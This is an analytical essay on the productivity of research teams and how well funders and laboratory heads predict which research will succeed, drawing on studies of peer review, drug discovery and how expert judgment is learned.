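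Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied within the month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. They discuss a 1995 paper that reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, an exotic state of matter, from sodium atoms. Another group had just made one from rubidium, so the sodium paper extended a discovery rather than displacing one. It scores −0.55 on the old index and +0.61 on the new measure. This is partly because, on the new measure, a reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper itself can never produce a negative score, and most papers cite plenty of obscure work.

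This objection is strong because it means a paper can score well on the new measure just by attracting far more citations than most of its references. Prize-winning papers do that almost by definition, and larger teams also receive more citations, so the measure could rate both highly even if neither had displaced earlier work. Lin and colleagues' defence of the original claim is weaker. They show that, among papers with equally long reference lists, teams are more likely than solo authors to write strongly developmental papers, those in the bottom 5 per cent of the old index. This supports the half of the claim about large teams, but it doesn't show that small teams write more of the most disruptive papers.

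These findings are only weak evidence about how many people one director can manage, because team size here means the number of authors on a paper, and a laboratory of 30 can publish papers with three authors each. Funders may also influence how bold a team is. Wu and colleagues found that small teams funded by major government agencies were no more disruptive than large teams. They suggest that cautious reviewers, or applicants trying to please them, could be the cause.

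### Institutes that made major discoveries

In *Major Discoveries, Creativity, and the Dynamics of Science* (2011), J. Rogers Hollingsworth and Ellen Jane Hollingsworth studied the institutes where biomedical discoveries were made in twentieth-century Britain, France, Germany and the United States. They chose discoveries that had won a leading prize or come close to winning one, and used archives and interviews to study the institutes. Those with several such discoveries tended to be fairly small, with little hierarchy and frequent contact between scientists from different fields. The Rockefeller Institute in New York was their outstanding example. They argued that as institutes grew, the institutes split into departments whose members had less to do with each other.

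On this account, a director of a small institute can know the whole of its work and recruit people who will be useful to each other. But choosing cases by their prizes makes it hard to tell how often small, well-integrated institutes fail. The Hollingsworths did look at less successful institutes for comparison, but a historian who knows which institute won the prizes may more readily see good leadership there. Rockefeller was also rich, and its scientists had few teaching duties for much of the period. A large institute might have done as well with the same money and freedom.

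### Whether the head's attention is the cause

None of these studies recorded how much time laboratory heads gave to each project. The argument that returns fall because the head's attention is stretched therefore depends on ruling out other causes, such as added projects being weaker and queues for shared equipment.

The Canadian exponents are hard to reconcile with the view that attention explains most of the shortfall. Chemists' papers rose with funding to the power 0.84 and ecologists' to the power 0.39, but chemists presumably don't have twice as much attention as ecologists. Much of the gap must come from differences in the work, such as how readily money turns into publishable results. The choice of measure matters about as much as the field, since the same ecologists had an exponent of 0.73 when Fortin and Currie counted citations instead of papers.

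But studies that compare different laboratories could understate how much output suffers when a leader's attention is stretched, because better leaders may run larger teams. In Lucas's model of firms, a manager of talent x with n workers produces x × n^a, where a is less than 1, and more talented managers run larger teams. If each manager hires until another worker would add less than their wage, talent is proportional to n^(1−a) across teams. Output is then proportional to n^(1−a) × n^a, or n. A researcher who compared these teams would find that output rose in a straight line with size, even if every manager got much less from each extra worker. Science funders don't allocate money this neatly, but they do give more of it to people with good records. The straight line that Cook and colleagues found therefore doesn't rule out the possibility that larger teams stretch their leaders' attention.

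Following the same laboratory head over time avoids this problem, because her talent stays roughly the same. Fortin and Currie's result on changes in funding is therefore more suggestive than their exponents. It is consistent with heads having no attention to spare, but equally consistent with new money going to weaker projects, or with papers taking longer than four years to appear.

To isolate the effect of a laboratory head's attention, a study would have to change how much time she has while keeping her staff, money and equipment the same. This nearly happens when a head becomes a dean or gives up a heavy teaching load. *Superstar Extinction* (2010), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, used a more drastic event, the unexpected death of an eminent scientist, and found that collaborators were less productive for years afterwards. This is good evidence that leading scientists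 matter to the people around them, but it compares having a star with having none. It does not show what happens when a head divides the same hours among 20 people instead of ten.

With the British exponent of 0.57, a group of 20 produces about 5.5 times as many papers as a researcher working alone. If stretched attention explained the whole shortfall, a director who could give every member full attention would raise that to 20 times, an improvement of about 3.6-fold. With the ecologists' exponent of 0.39, the improvement would be about sixfold, and larger still if returns within a single laboratory fall faster than comparisons between laboratories suggest. These gains come only from giving every project the attention that a lone researcher gives her own. A director who also chose better projects could add to them, but data on laboratory size can't show by how much.

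## How accurately people pick the research that will succeed

A laboratory head who gave every project her full attention could still fund the wrong ones. The gain from choosing better depends on how much projects differ in value and how well anyone can tell in advance which are more valuable.

### What good selection is worth

Suppose she funds only her top-ranked proposal out of N. Project values follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and ρ is her predictive validity, the correlation between her scores and those values. A project that she rates z standard deviations above her average score will beat the average project by ρ × σ × z, on average. If the highest of N random draws from a bell curve lies m standard deviations above the mean, on average, then

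expected gain = ρ × σ × m.

Suppose a funder picks the proposal she rates highest out of 100, and that her ratings and the proposals' eventual value are jointly normally distributed. If the correlation between the two is 0.3, her pick will on average be 0.75 standard deviations more valuable than a random one. A correlation of 0.6 raises the gain to 1.5 standard deviations, and perfect foresight raises it to about 2.5.

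The gain grows slowly with the number of proposals, because m rises only from 1.5 for ten proposals to 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. With a validity of 0.3, going from 100 proposals to 1,000 raises the gain from 0.75 to 0.97 standard deviations. Keeping the original 100 and raising the validity to 0.4 would raise it slightly more, to 1.0.

Research values probably don't follow a bell curve, since a few projects seem to matter far more than the rest. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of value follows a bell curve, is a better approximation. Let σ now be the standard deviation of that logarithm, and ρ the correlation between her scores and it. The expected value of a project that she rates z, in multiples of the median project, is

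E = exp(ρσz + (1 − ρ²)σ²/2).

The first term in the brackets reflects what she foresaw. The second reflects what she could not foresee, and it raises the average because good luck can add much more to a project's value than bad luck can take away. With σ = 1.5, a project rated z = 2.5 is worth on average about 8.6 times the median project if the validity is 0.3, 19.5 times if it is 0.6, and 42.5 times with perfect foresight. A project picked at random is worth on average 3.1 times the median.

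The next table divides these values by the value of a random pick, and adds two less skewed distributions.

| σ | Share of all value in the top tenth of projects | Validity 0.3 | Validity 0.6 | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22% | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 1.0 | 39% | 2.0 | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | 59% | 2.8 | 6.3 | 13.8 |

A judge with perfect foresight does about twice as well as one with a validity of 0.3 when σ is 0.5, and about five times as well when σ is 1.5. But perfect foresight may be impossible. If chance limited every judge to a validity of 0.4, the best possible judge would do only about a third better than one with 0.3, even in the bottom row. There is therefore much room for improvement only if research values are very uneven and someone could predict them much better than people do now.

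Citations, at least, are spread very unevenly across research grants. *Big Names or Big Ideas* (Danielle Li and Leila Agha, 2015) tracked 137,215 grants that the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008. The median grant led to papers with 116 citations in total, and the mean was 291. If the distribution is lognormal, the ratio of mean to median implies a σ of about 1.4, although some of the spread comes from differences between fields and from older grants having had longer to collect citations.

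### Review scores and later citations

Panels of scientists score applications to the NIH, which converts each score into a percentile among the applications that the same panel reviewed, where lower is better. Li and Agha studied only funded grants, because an unfunded project would probably produce less regardless of its merits. Among grants that the same panel reviewed in the same year, those scored 10 percentile points worse tended to receive about 20 per cent fewer citations.

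Reviewers might achieve this by favouring applicants with long publication lists. When Li and Agha compared applicants with similar publications, past grants, experience and institutions, the difference shrank from 20 to 15 per cent. A funder doesn't mind whether accuracy comes from the proposal or the applicant's record, so the 20 per cent figure is the better measure of how well panels choose. The 15 per cent figure is an estimate of what reviewers add to that record.

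Panels' scores predicted the biggest successes best. A score ten points worse went with 22 per cent fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1 per cent, and the relationship was steepest among the best-scoring grants. Panels did not help screen out grants that led to papers hardly anyone cited, but most weak applications had been eliminated before they could enter Li and Agha's sample.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, analysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores in the top 20 percentiles, since the NIH now seldom funds grants with worse scores. Among these, scores explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in productivity, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09. If someone picked one grant at random from the more-cited half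 and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score only 54 per cent of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 17 per cent produced no citations.

These results are compatible with Li and Agha's. Fang and colleagues also found that each additional percentile point was associated with 9.6 fewer citations. Grants 20 points apart therefore differed by about 190 citations on average, which is more than the median grant received. Individual grants vary by hundreds of citations, so a score poorly predicts how any one grant will do, but a funder with thousands of grants can still gain a good deal from a difference in the average.

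Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers might identify only the top 20 per cent of applications and let the NIH choose among them at random. Suppose the agency could afford to fund half of that group. Choosing by score would give the funded grants an average percentile of 5, where lower is better, compared with 10 under a lottery. By the paper's own estimate of how citations vary with percentile, each grant would then bring about 48 more citations on average. Fang and colleagues warn that part of this relationship may be spurious, because later grants faced stricter cut-offs and benefited from rising citation rates. But Li and Agha found a relationship at least as strong when they compared grants from the same year. A lottery might still be worthwhile if it saved reviewers enough time.

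Correlating scores with raw citations also understates any judge's accuracy. If project values are lognormal with σ = 1.5, the scores of a judge who ranked every project correctly would correlate only about 0.51 with the raw values, because her scores would rise steadily while the values rose much faster at the top.

### Range restriction

Both studies left out most applications, and this lowers the correlation for a reason that has nothing to do with the reviewers. Suppose the laboratory head's scores have a validity of 0.6 across all 100 proposals, and she funds her top ten. Those ten all have high scores, so the scores differ little, but luck varies among them as much as it would among any other projects. The correlation among the ten falls to about 0.29. Statisticians call this range restriction. With bell-shaped distributions, the correlation among the selected projects is

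r = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²),

where u is the standard deviation of the scores among the selected projects, divided by the standard deviation in the whole pool. For the top tenth of a bell curve, u is 0.41.

She would learn little from her own record about how good a judge she is, because with only ten projects, an observed correlation of 0.29 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.8.

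The formula can also be reversed to estimate how well scores predict value across all NIH applications. For the top fifth of a pool, u is 0.47, so the correlation of 0.09 that Fang and colleagues found would correspond to about 0.19 across the whole pool, which is still low. This estimate is rough because the formula assumes that scores predict value equally well throughout the pool. The true figure would be lower if the relationship is steeper among the best applications, as Li and Agha found for funded grants, and higher if reviewers are especially good at spotting hopeless applications.

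Some evidence suggests that reviewers agree more about weak applications than about strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81 to 82 per cent of the poorer applications, but for only 33 to 35 per cent of the top-scoring ones. Chance explains some of this difference, because two reviewers who each reject most applications will often reject the same one by coincidence but will seldom choose the same one to fund.

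### How much reviewers disagree

When two reviewers give the same proposal very different scores, at least one score is far from the proposal's true value. We can therefore use disagreement to detect human error without waiting for results.

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. The reviewers did not agree at all on which applications were better, and the outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on what it proposed. Range restriction affects this result too, because every application had won funding, either immediately or after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. The experiment therefore shows that reviewers struggle to rank good proposals. The problem seems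 to extend to weaker proposals, since 412 scientists who each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals, half of which the agency had rejected, also agreed very little.

Discussion makes the reviewers on a panel agree more, but it may not make them more accurate. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports that agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. After discussion, agreement rose to 0.67 within panels, but between panels it was −0.05, no better than chance.

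In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected the largest recent data set, 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They calculated the reliability of a single review, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. Reliability ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder.

Low agreement between reviewers limits how well a single reviewer's scores can predict a project's later value. If a fraction R of the variation in scores is common to all reviewers, a typical reviewer's scores cannot have a correlation above √R with that value or with anything else outside the review. Based on the Norwegian figures, the limit is between 0.42 and 0.54 for a single review, and averaging several reviews raises it.

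Hesselberg and colleagues also found that consistent differences in how harshly reviewers score accounted for only 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement. Correcting every score for these differences would have reduced disagreement by about 1.5 per cent. Most of the disagreement depended on the particular combination of reviewer and application. Reviewers whom the funders had chosen for their subject knowledge disagreed about 15 per cent more than other reviewers. They may notice debatable points that others miss, or funders may send them the most difficult applications.

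Reliability, like validity, depends on the pool of applications. Among the Norwegian funders, the Foundation Dam had the smallest disagreements between reviewers, averaging about half a point on a seven-point scale, but also the lowest reliability. Its applications received such similar scores that even small disagreements could change their order. By contrast, Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found very high agreement among reviewers of proposals to a European Union scheme for researchers. Reviewers who agree can still be wrong, however, since they may share the same mistake.

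### Specialists, outsiders and novel proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found two patterns in reviewers' scores that may be systematic mistakes. They ran a grant competition at an American medical school for ideas about hormone-related disease, and randomly assigned 150 short proposals to 142 accomplished researchers, some from the field and some from outside it. Each researcher scored about 15 proposals on a scale of 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them.

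Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. The closest reviewers scored a proposal about one point lower than the most distant ones did. Reviewers were assigned at random, so the gap can't be explained by specialists receiving worse proposals. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists see more of a proposal's flaws. Ranking the proposals by the closest experts' scores alone would have moved the average proposal by more than 30 places out of 150. A funder who sends some proposals to specialists and others to generalists therefore gives an advantage to the proposals that generalists review.

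A librarian assigned subject keywords to each proposal, and Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty as the share of possible keyword pairs that had never appeared together in a database of some 21 million articles. Scores rose with novelty at first, but the most novel proposals scored badly. This part of the study is weaker because nobody can randomly vary a proposal's novelty while keeping everything else about it the same. Boudreau and colleagues controlled for the proposal's topic, its length and its author's record, but they cannot rule out that very novel projects turn out worse on average.

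Reviewers might also undervalue novel projects even when they correctly predict the most likely result. Suppose a conventional project has a median value of 1 and a σ of 0.5, and a novel one has a median value of 0.5 and a σ of 1.5. The conventional project will usually do better, but the novel one has a higher expected value (1.54 versus 1.13) because it has a small chance of being worth a great deal. A reviewer who asks how each project will probably turn out will prefer the conventional one, even though a funder with hundreds of grants should prefer the novel one.

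Li and Agha found that the best scores predict the most-cited papers, which is some evidence against the view that panels reject bold work. This evidence is limited because a highly cited paper need not be novel, and we can't tell from their data what happened to the novel proposals that panels rejected.

### Drug discovery as a test

Pharmaceutical research has a clearer measure of success than citations, because a drug either wins approval after clinical trials or does not. Its history is also a rough test of whether working faster helps. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, point out that in the 1980s and 1990s the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold, and that after the mid-1990s the cost of testing them against a protein fell tenfold. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly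 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, mostly because companies had to pay for so many failures.

Scannell and Bosley explain the contrast with a model much like the one for the laboratory head. Every candidate drug has a score on some early test, such as its effect on diseased mice, and a true value in patients. The company takes forward the candidates with the highest scores, and those whose true value is above some threshold succeed. Scannell and Bosley apply the idea of predictive validity to these tests, and also to a chemist's gut feeling or the ranking from a management meeting.

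Suppose 1 per cent of candidates would work in patients, the test has a validity of 0.4, and the company takes forward the top-scoring candidate in every 1,000. On the model's bell-curve assumptions, about 14 per cent of its choices would succeed. Testing ten times as many candidates and taking forward the top one in 10,000 would raise that to 21 per cent, while keeping the original number and raising the test's validity to 0.5 would raise it to 23 per cent. Over much of the range that Scannell and Bosley examined, raising validity by 0.1 likewise did more than testing ten times as many candidates. When validity is very low, extra testing achieves almost nothing. At a validity of 0.1, testing ten times as many candidates would raise the success rate only from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent.

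Adding more tests doesn't make up for poor ones either. In one of their simulations, the company had to screen 14 candidates for each success it found when it used a single test with a validity of 0.9. With three tests in a row, each with a validity of 0.6, it had to screen 70, and a larger share of the candidates that passed all three were failures. A second test can even make the choices worse if its results agree closely with the first test's but correlate weakly with what happens in patients. A second reviewer who overlooks the same things as the first would cause the same problem.

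Scannell and Bosley suggest that the average validity of the tests has fallen over time. Their hypothesis is that a good animal model of a disease leads to good drugs, after which companies have less reason to study that disease, so researchers are left with the diseases for which the models are poor. They don't measure the decline directly. In their model, success rates could also fall even if the tests were as good as ever, because a new drug has to be better to succeed as existing drugs improve.

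Either way, the model shows that progress can depend strongly on how well people choose. It also shows that people can choose better without having better minds. A company that replaces a misleading mouse model with a good one gives its managers better information, which raises both the task ceiling and their accuracy.

After a run of failures, AstraZeneca reviewed its projects and introduced a framework called the "5Rs" to improve its choices. Teams had to show that they had the right biological target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. The company also tried to stop judging its scientists by how many projects they started. Paul Morgan and colleagues at the company reported in *Impact of a Five-Dimensional Framework on R&D Productivity at AstraZeneca* (2018) that a much larger share of drug candidates then made it through clinical trials.

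This result is encouraging, but it comes from comparing one company before and after a reform, and the success rate could have risen without better judgment. Companies tend to reform after unusually bad years, which are usually followed by better ones whatever the company does. Genetic evidence about which targets cause disease was also becoming more plentiful for everyone.

Greater selectivity could also explain a higher success rate. Suppose one in ten of a company's candidates would succeed in trials, and its managers' rankings have a validity of 0.4. If the company takes the top 30 of every 100 candidates into trials, about 19 per cent of those 30 succeed. If it takes only the top ten, about 27 per cent succeed, even though the managers are no better at ranking, but the number of successful drugs falls from nearly six to fewer than three. Establishing whether AstraZeneca's managers had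 become better judges would require their rankings from before and after the reform, the results of projects they ranked low, and a comparison with similar companies that didn't change.

### Human error and unpredictable outcomes

Disagreement between reviewers makes it possible to separate out one part of human error. The validity of a typical single review is

√reliability × validity of the average of all possible reviewers.

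If a single review has a reliability of 0.25 and a validity of 0.2, the average of a very large number of reviews would have a validity of 0.4. In the lognormal example with σ at 1.5, a project that one reviewer rated 2.5 standard deviations above the mean would be worth about 2.0 times as much as a random pick. A project that the average of all reviewers rated as highly would be worth 3.7 times as much. The difference comes from individual reviewers' errors, which averaging more reviews could in principle remove.

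Perfect foresight would bring 13.8 times the value of a random pick, and the remaining gap, from 3.7 to 13.8, is much harder to explain. It may come partly from mistakes that nearly all reviewers make, partly from events nobody could have foreseen, and partly from the measure of success. If citations had a correlation of only 0.5 with a project's real worth, and a judge could foresee that worth perfectly but nothing else about its citations, her scores would also have a correlation of only 0.5 with citations. A study that used citations would then make the project's worth look far less predictable than it is.

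About 1 per cent of the grants in Li and Agha's data had scores worse than the 50th percentile, but NIH officials funded them anyway. These grants did better than their scores would have suggested, which hints that the officials may have known something the panels' scores did not reflect. However, the officials were picking a very small number of exceptions from a very large pool of rejected applications.

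If a machine beat people who had the same information, that would be stronger evidence that people make the same mistakes. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) reduced 120 published management papers to short pitches without methods or results. They asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members which of four tiers of journal had published each paper. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The experts' majority vote was right 41.6 per cent of the time, and a small language model that Gong and colleagues had trained on 4,479 other pitches was right 59.2 per cent.

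So the pitches contained information that the experts did not use. But that information indicated which journal had published a paper, which is a poor measure of the value of the research, and the model may have learned which topics each journal tends to publish. The model also saw thousands of examples with the answers, while the editors relied on what they had learned during their careers. The experts might have narrowed the gap with the same practice.

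Measuring how much of a project's outcome is due to chance requires running the same project many times. Jaffe and Sherburn could do this for small machine-learning experiments, but nobody funds many identical laboratories to each run the same five-year project.

The lottery that Fang and colleagues favour would supply part of the missing evidence. New Zealand's Health Research Council already uses one for some of its grants. If a funder scored every application, drew the winners at random from the whole pool and then followed their results, it could measure how well scores predict results across the full range of scores, not just among the highest. But the scores and results would not show whether the reviewers had all overlooked a relevant fact or nobody could have known it.

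## How research judgment is learned and what slows the learning

Someone who overlooks a useful clue in a proposal may never have had the chance to learn that it matters. Experience reliably teaches people which clues to trust in some occupations, but in others people work for decades without learning much.

### The conditions for expert intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that professionals' confident judgments are often wrong, while Gary Klein mostly studied experts whose quick judgments were excellent. They expected to disagree when they worked together, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they mostly agreed about when to trust an expert's intuition. They adopted Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition, in which something in the situation calls up a memory that supplies the answer. Nurses in one intensive care unit,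 for example, could tell that a newborn was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how they knew.

Learning judgment this way requires a situation with reliable clues and long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. The nurses had both. Share traders also get quick feedback, but almost no public information predicts which shares will rise, so there is almost nothing to learn. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus among researchers that people do become expert at making decisions, but only under conditions that can be specified.

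Research directors have some reliable clues, since reviewers' scores are weak predictors of later citations. But the feedback directors get on their decisions is slow, often ambiguous and almost entirely missing for projects they turn down. Their decisions can also distort the feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor whose predictions about who would develop typhoid often came true. He felt patients' tongues to check, without washing his hands in between, and so infected them. A laboratory head who gives her favourite projects the best postdoctoral researchers and first use of the microscope will likewise tend to see them succeed.

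Professionals are often expert at only part of their job. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by James Shanteau, who found expertise among physicists, mathematicians and livestock judges, but poor performance among college admissions officers and people who select staff. A research director does both kinds of work. *My research process* counts several skills besides choosing problems as research taste, such as telling an interesting anomaly from noise and knowing when to drop a line of enquiry. A laboratory head who has seen hundreds of odd measurements, and usually found out within days what caused them, is probably good at judging them. She may be worse at choosing which proposals to fund, because that work is more like college admissions.

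A researcher may not be able to tell from her own confidence whether her judgment is good. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

### What one career can teach

Suppose the laboratory head sees 150 projects finish in a thirty-year career. She uses one rule of thumb to choose 75 of them and another to choose the other 75. The better rule picks projects that succeed 40 per cent of the time, and the worse rule picks projects that succeed 30 per cent of the time. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is

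√(0.4 × 0.6/75 + 0.3 × 0.7/75) = 0.077,

or about eight percentage points. The true difference of ten points is little more than one standard error.

When she retires, the worse rule will have about a one in nine chance of being level with the better one or ahead of it. Halfway through her career, when she could still use the answer, the chance is about one in five. She would need about 710 projects, or nearly five careers, to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

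She could learn faster by grading projects on a scale instead of counting successes, or by checking several rules against the same 150 projects. But if she checks 20 useless rules, on average one will look significant by chance. In other ways the example makes learning look easier than it is. It assumes that she knows for certain which projects succeeded, assigns them to the two rules at random, and works in a field where the same things make a project succeed throughout her career. If she has to wait five years for each set of results before revising her rules, she gets only about six revisions in thirty years.

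These numbers don't depend on her memory or intelligence. A perfect statistician who saw only the same 150 results would be just as unsure which rule was better.

### Shared records and mentors

Twenty laboratory heads who each finish five projects a year could collect 710 results in just over seven years if they pooled their records. Over thirty years they would have 3,000 results, and the standard error would fall to 1.7 points. They would have to agree on what counts as success and write down why they chose each project when they chose it. They would still not know how the proposals they all rejected would have turned out.

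Records can also make a director more consistent. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment in which Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from their scores on a personality test. He then built a statistical model of each clinician's judgments. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, probably because a model gives each score the same weight every time. Some of a director's mistakes may also come from applying a sensible rule unevenly, which more experience won't necessarily fix. But such a model needs many similar cases, a measurable outcome and fairly stable conditions, and research often lacks all three.

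A mentor can replace feedback that takes five years with feedback that takes an afternoon. A student guesses what her supervisor will think of a proposal, asks, and finds out at once. She learns the supervisor's judgment this way, including the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose the supervisor's ratings of proposals correlate at 0.4 with how the projects turn out, and the student's ratings come to correlate at 0.8 with the supervisor's. If the student has no other source of insight, her ratings will correlate with how projects turn out at 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32.

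Mentoring works best when somebody has checked what the mentor teaches. Researchers interviewed intensive care nurses about particular cases and identified the signs they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. They confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and turned them into a training programme. Blood tests could show whether those nurses were right, but a senior scientist's advice about which problems are worth ten years of work has usually not been tested in a comparable way.

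### The burden of knowledge

A research director also has to learn what other people have already discovered, which grows every year. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2008), the economist Benjamin Jones argues that each generation of innovators must either study longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or learn a narrower field, which makes them more dependent on colleagues.

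In Jones's model, the share of a field that one person masters is the amount she learns divided by the depth of the field. Someone who masters a quarter of what a project needs has to work in a team of four. If the field becomes 50 per cent deeper and new researchers learn 20 per cent more than their teachers did, each of them masters only a fifth of what a project needs, and the team grows to five.

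Jones tested the idea on American patents from 1975 to 1999 and found three trends:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Age at first patent | Rose by 0.66 years per decade |
| Chance that a lone inventor's next patent is in a different field | Fell by about 6 per cent per decade |
| Average number of inventors on a patent | Rose from 1.73 to 2.33 |

The trend in age is the least secure. The patent records don't give birth dates, so Jones looked inventors up in a public database. He found a unique match for about a quarter of them, and those he matched were not a random sample. He also counted only people whose first patent came between the ages of 25 and 35, which may hide part of any change, but he found similar trends with other age ranges.

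Inventors in deeper fields hardly start later than those in other fields, if depth is measured by the number of earlier patents on which a patent directly or indirectly builds. The average age at first patent was about 29 in 31 of 36 technical categories. Deeper fields had larger teams and narrower specialists. Jones explains this by career choice. If one field demanded many more years of study without paying more, people would avoid it until the rewards rose, so people in all fields end up studying for about as long and adjust by specialising.

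A later start reduces a director's experience only slightly. Even if the age trend continued for fifty years, she would start about 3.3 years later and see roughly 16 fewer of her 150 projects finish. The standard error in comparing the two rules would rise only from 7.7 to 8.2 points. A later start could matter more for the very best researchers. In *Age and Great Invention* (2008), Jones reports that Nobel Prize winners and great inventors have become much less productive when young and do not make up for it after middle age.

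Narrower knowledge is probably the bigger problem, because a director has to compare projects from different fields. Jones mentions that broader expertise may make someone better at judging which ideas are feasible and valuable, but he does not test this. His evidence is about inventors, most of whom direct little research. It supports a limit on how much one person can know, which an organisation can partly overcome by employing more specialists.

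### Attention in large fields

Directors can learn from experiments they didn't run by reading about them. Someone who reads 200 papers a year can cover a fifth of a field that publishes 1,000, but only one paper in 500 if the field publishes 100,000. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that overloaded readers in large fields make sense of new papers by relating them to famous ones, and miss ideas that don't fit. They also argue that new ideas arrive so fast that each draws attention from the others before any can spread.

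Chu and Evans examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In a field with 1,000 new papers a year, the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers had a correlation of 0.25 with the next year's ranking. With 100,000 papers a year, the correlation was 0.74. In the largest fields, the most-cited papers received the same number of citations each year, while papers just outside the top 1 per cent received about 17 per cent fewer each year. The share of new papers that disrupted earlier work more than they built on it was 49 per cent in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 13 per cent in fields with 100,000.

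Some of these patterns may have little to do with overload. The top papers in a small field may differ by only a few citations, so chance can easily change their order, while the gaps in a large field are wider. The fall in disruption was measured with the same index that critics say is sensitive to the length of reference lists. It is harder to explain without overload why famous papers keep their citations while slightly less famous ones fade. But researchers also cite famous papers to show where their work belongs, so citations are an imperfect guide to what they read and learn from.

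Fields also tend to grow as they age, and an old field may concentrate on a few papers because they turned out to be right. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, call the passage of time an important alternative explanation, but they found that field size still mattered after they allowed for it. They also found that experienced researchers cited famous papers more as their fields grew, and that a field's current size affected this more than its size when the researchers entered. This suggests that researchers are responding to the current number of papers, not just keeping the reading habits they formed early on.

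### Taste as a stock that wears away

In online forum discussions of AI forecasts, some writers treat research taste as a stock that people build up from experiments and lose as the frontier of their field moves. *You can't skip exploration*, which sets out this view at length, compares taste to capital that depreciates. A good instinct about which experiments will be informative comes from having run similar ones, and it becomes less useful as researchers move on to different questions. Taste depreciates slowly in a settled field and can depreciate very fast in AI.

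A simple equation captures the idea. If a researcher gains the same amount of taste from each experiment and loses a fixed share of her stock each year, her taste levels off at

taste = gain per experiment × experiments per year / share lost per year.

If a researcher gains one unit of judgment from each of 20 experiments a year and loses 10 per cent of her stock annually in a slow-changing field, she levels off at 200 units. In a faster field, where she loses 40 per cent, she levels off at 50. Waiting for results lowers these levels, because a lesson about a choice she made five years ago has already lost about 41 per cent of its value in the slower field and 92 per cent in the faster one.

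On this view, faster experiments should improve both human and AI judgment, since both would learn from more results and get them sooner. But if every laboratory runs twice as many experiments and the frontier moves twice as fast, the share of judgment lost each year also doubles, so judgment reaches the same final level sooner. Faster experiments raise that level if one laboratory speeds up more than the rest, or if each experiment moves the frontier less because the easy discoveries have already been made. Learning from a larger share of a field's experiments would also raise it. *You can't skip exploration* notes that copies of an AI system could share their observations directly, whereas people pass on much of their experience through talk and writing, which lose a lot of it.

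More time to think should not improve a research director's taste, because thinking produces no new results, but it can help her use the taste she has to plan a better experiment. *You can't skip exploration* also allows that an accurate simulation can replace some real experiments. In mathematics, where checking an argument is much of the experiment, thinking time may be nearly enough. A patient reader might also find lessons in old laboratory records that nobody had studied properly, so the claim is strongest in fields that have already studied their records well.

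The argument for this view is plausible but rests mostly on analogy. Better evidence would come from measuring how much directors' accuracy improves after more experiments and how much it falls when their field changes. *You can't skip exploration* lists the accumulation of taste among the things forecasters still need to quantify. *Reinforcement learning agency and taste*, another forum post, also holds that learned intuitions improve through exploration. It observes that language models have improved steadily at proofs and coding but lagged in long-term research taste. This difference is consistent with feedback being important, since proofs and code are easy to check, but it could have other causes.

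### Slow learning and the skill people could reach

In the invented example below, the predictive validity of two directors rises as they see more finished projects. One learns quickly towards a limit of 0.4, and the other slowly towards a limit of 0.9.

| Finished projects | Quick learner, limit 0.4 | Slow learner, limit 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| 150 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 300 | 0.40 | 0.62 |

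Both directors retire after 150 projects with the same skill, but only the slow learner would have improved with another career's worth of results. To tell them apart, a funder could check whether directors were still improving late in their careers. The funder would have to combine the records of many directors, because a correlation of 0.3 measured on 75 projects has a 95 per cent interval from about 0.1 to 0.5. Even then, a director might have stopped improving only because her old lessons went out of date as fast as she learned new ones.

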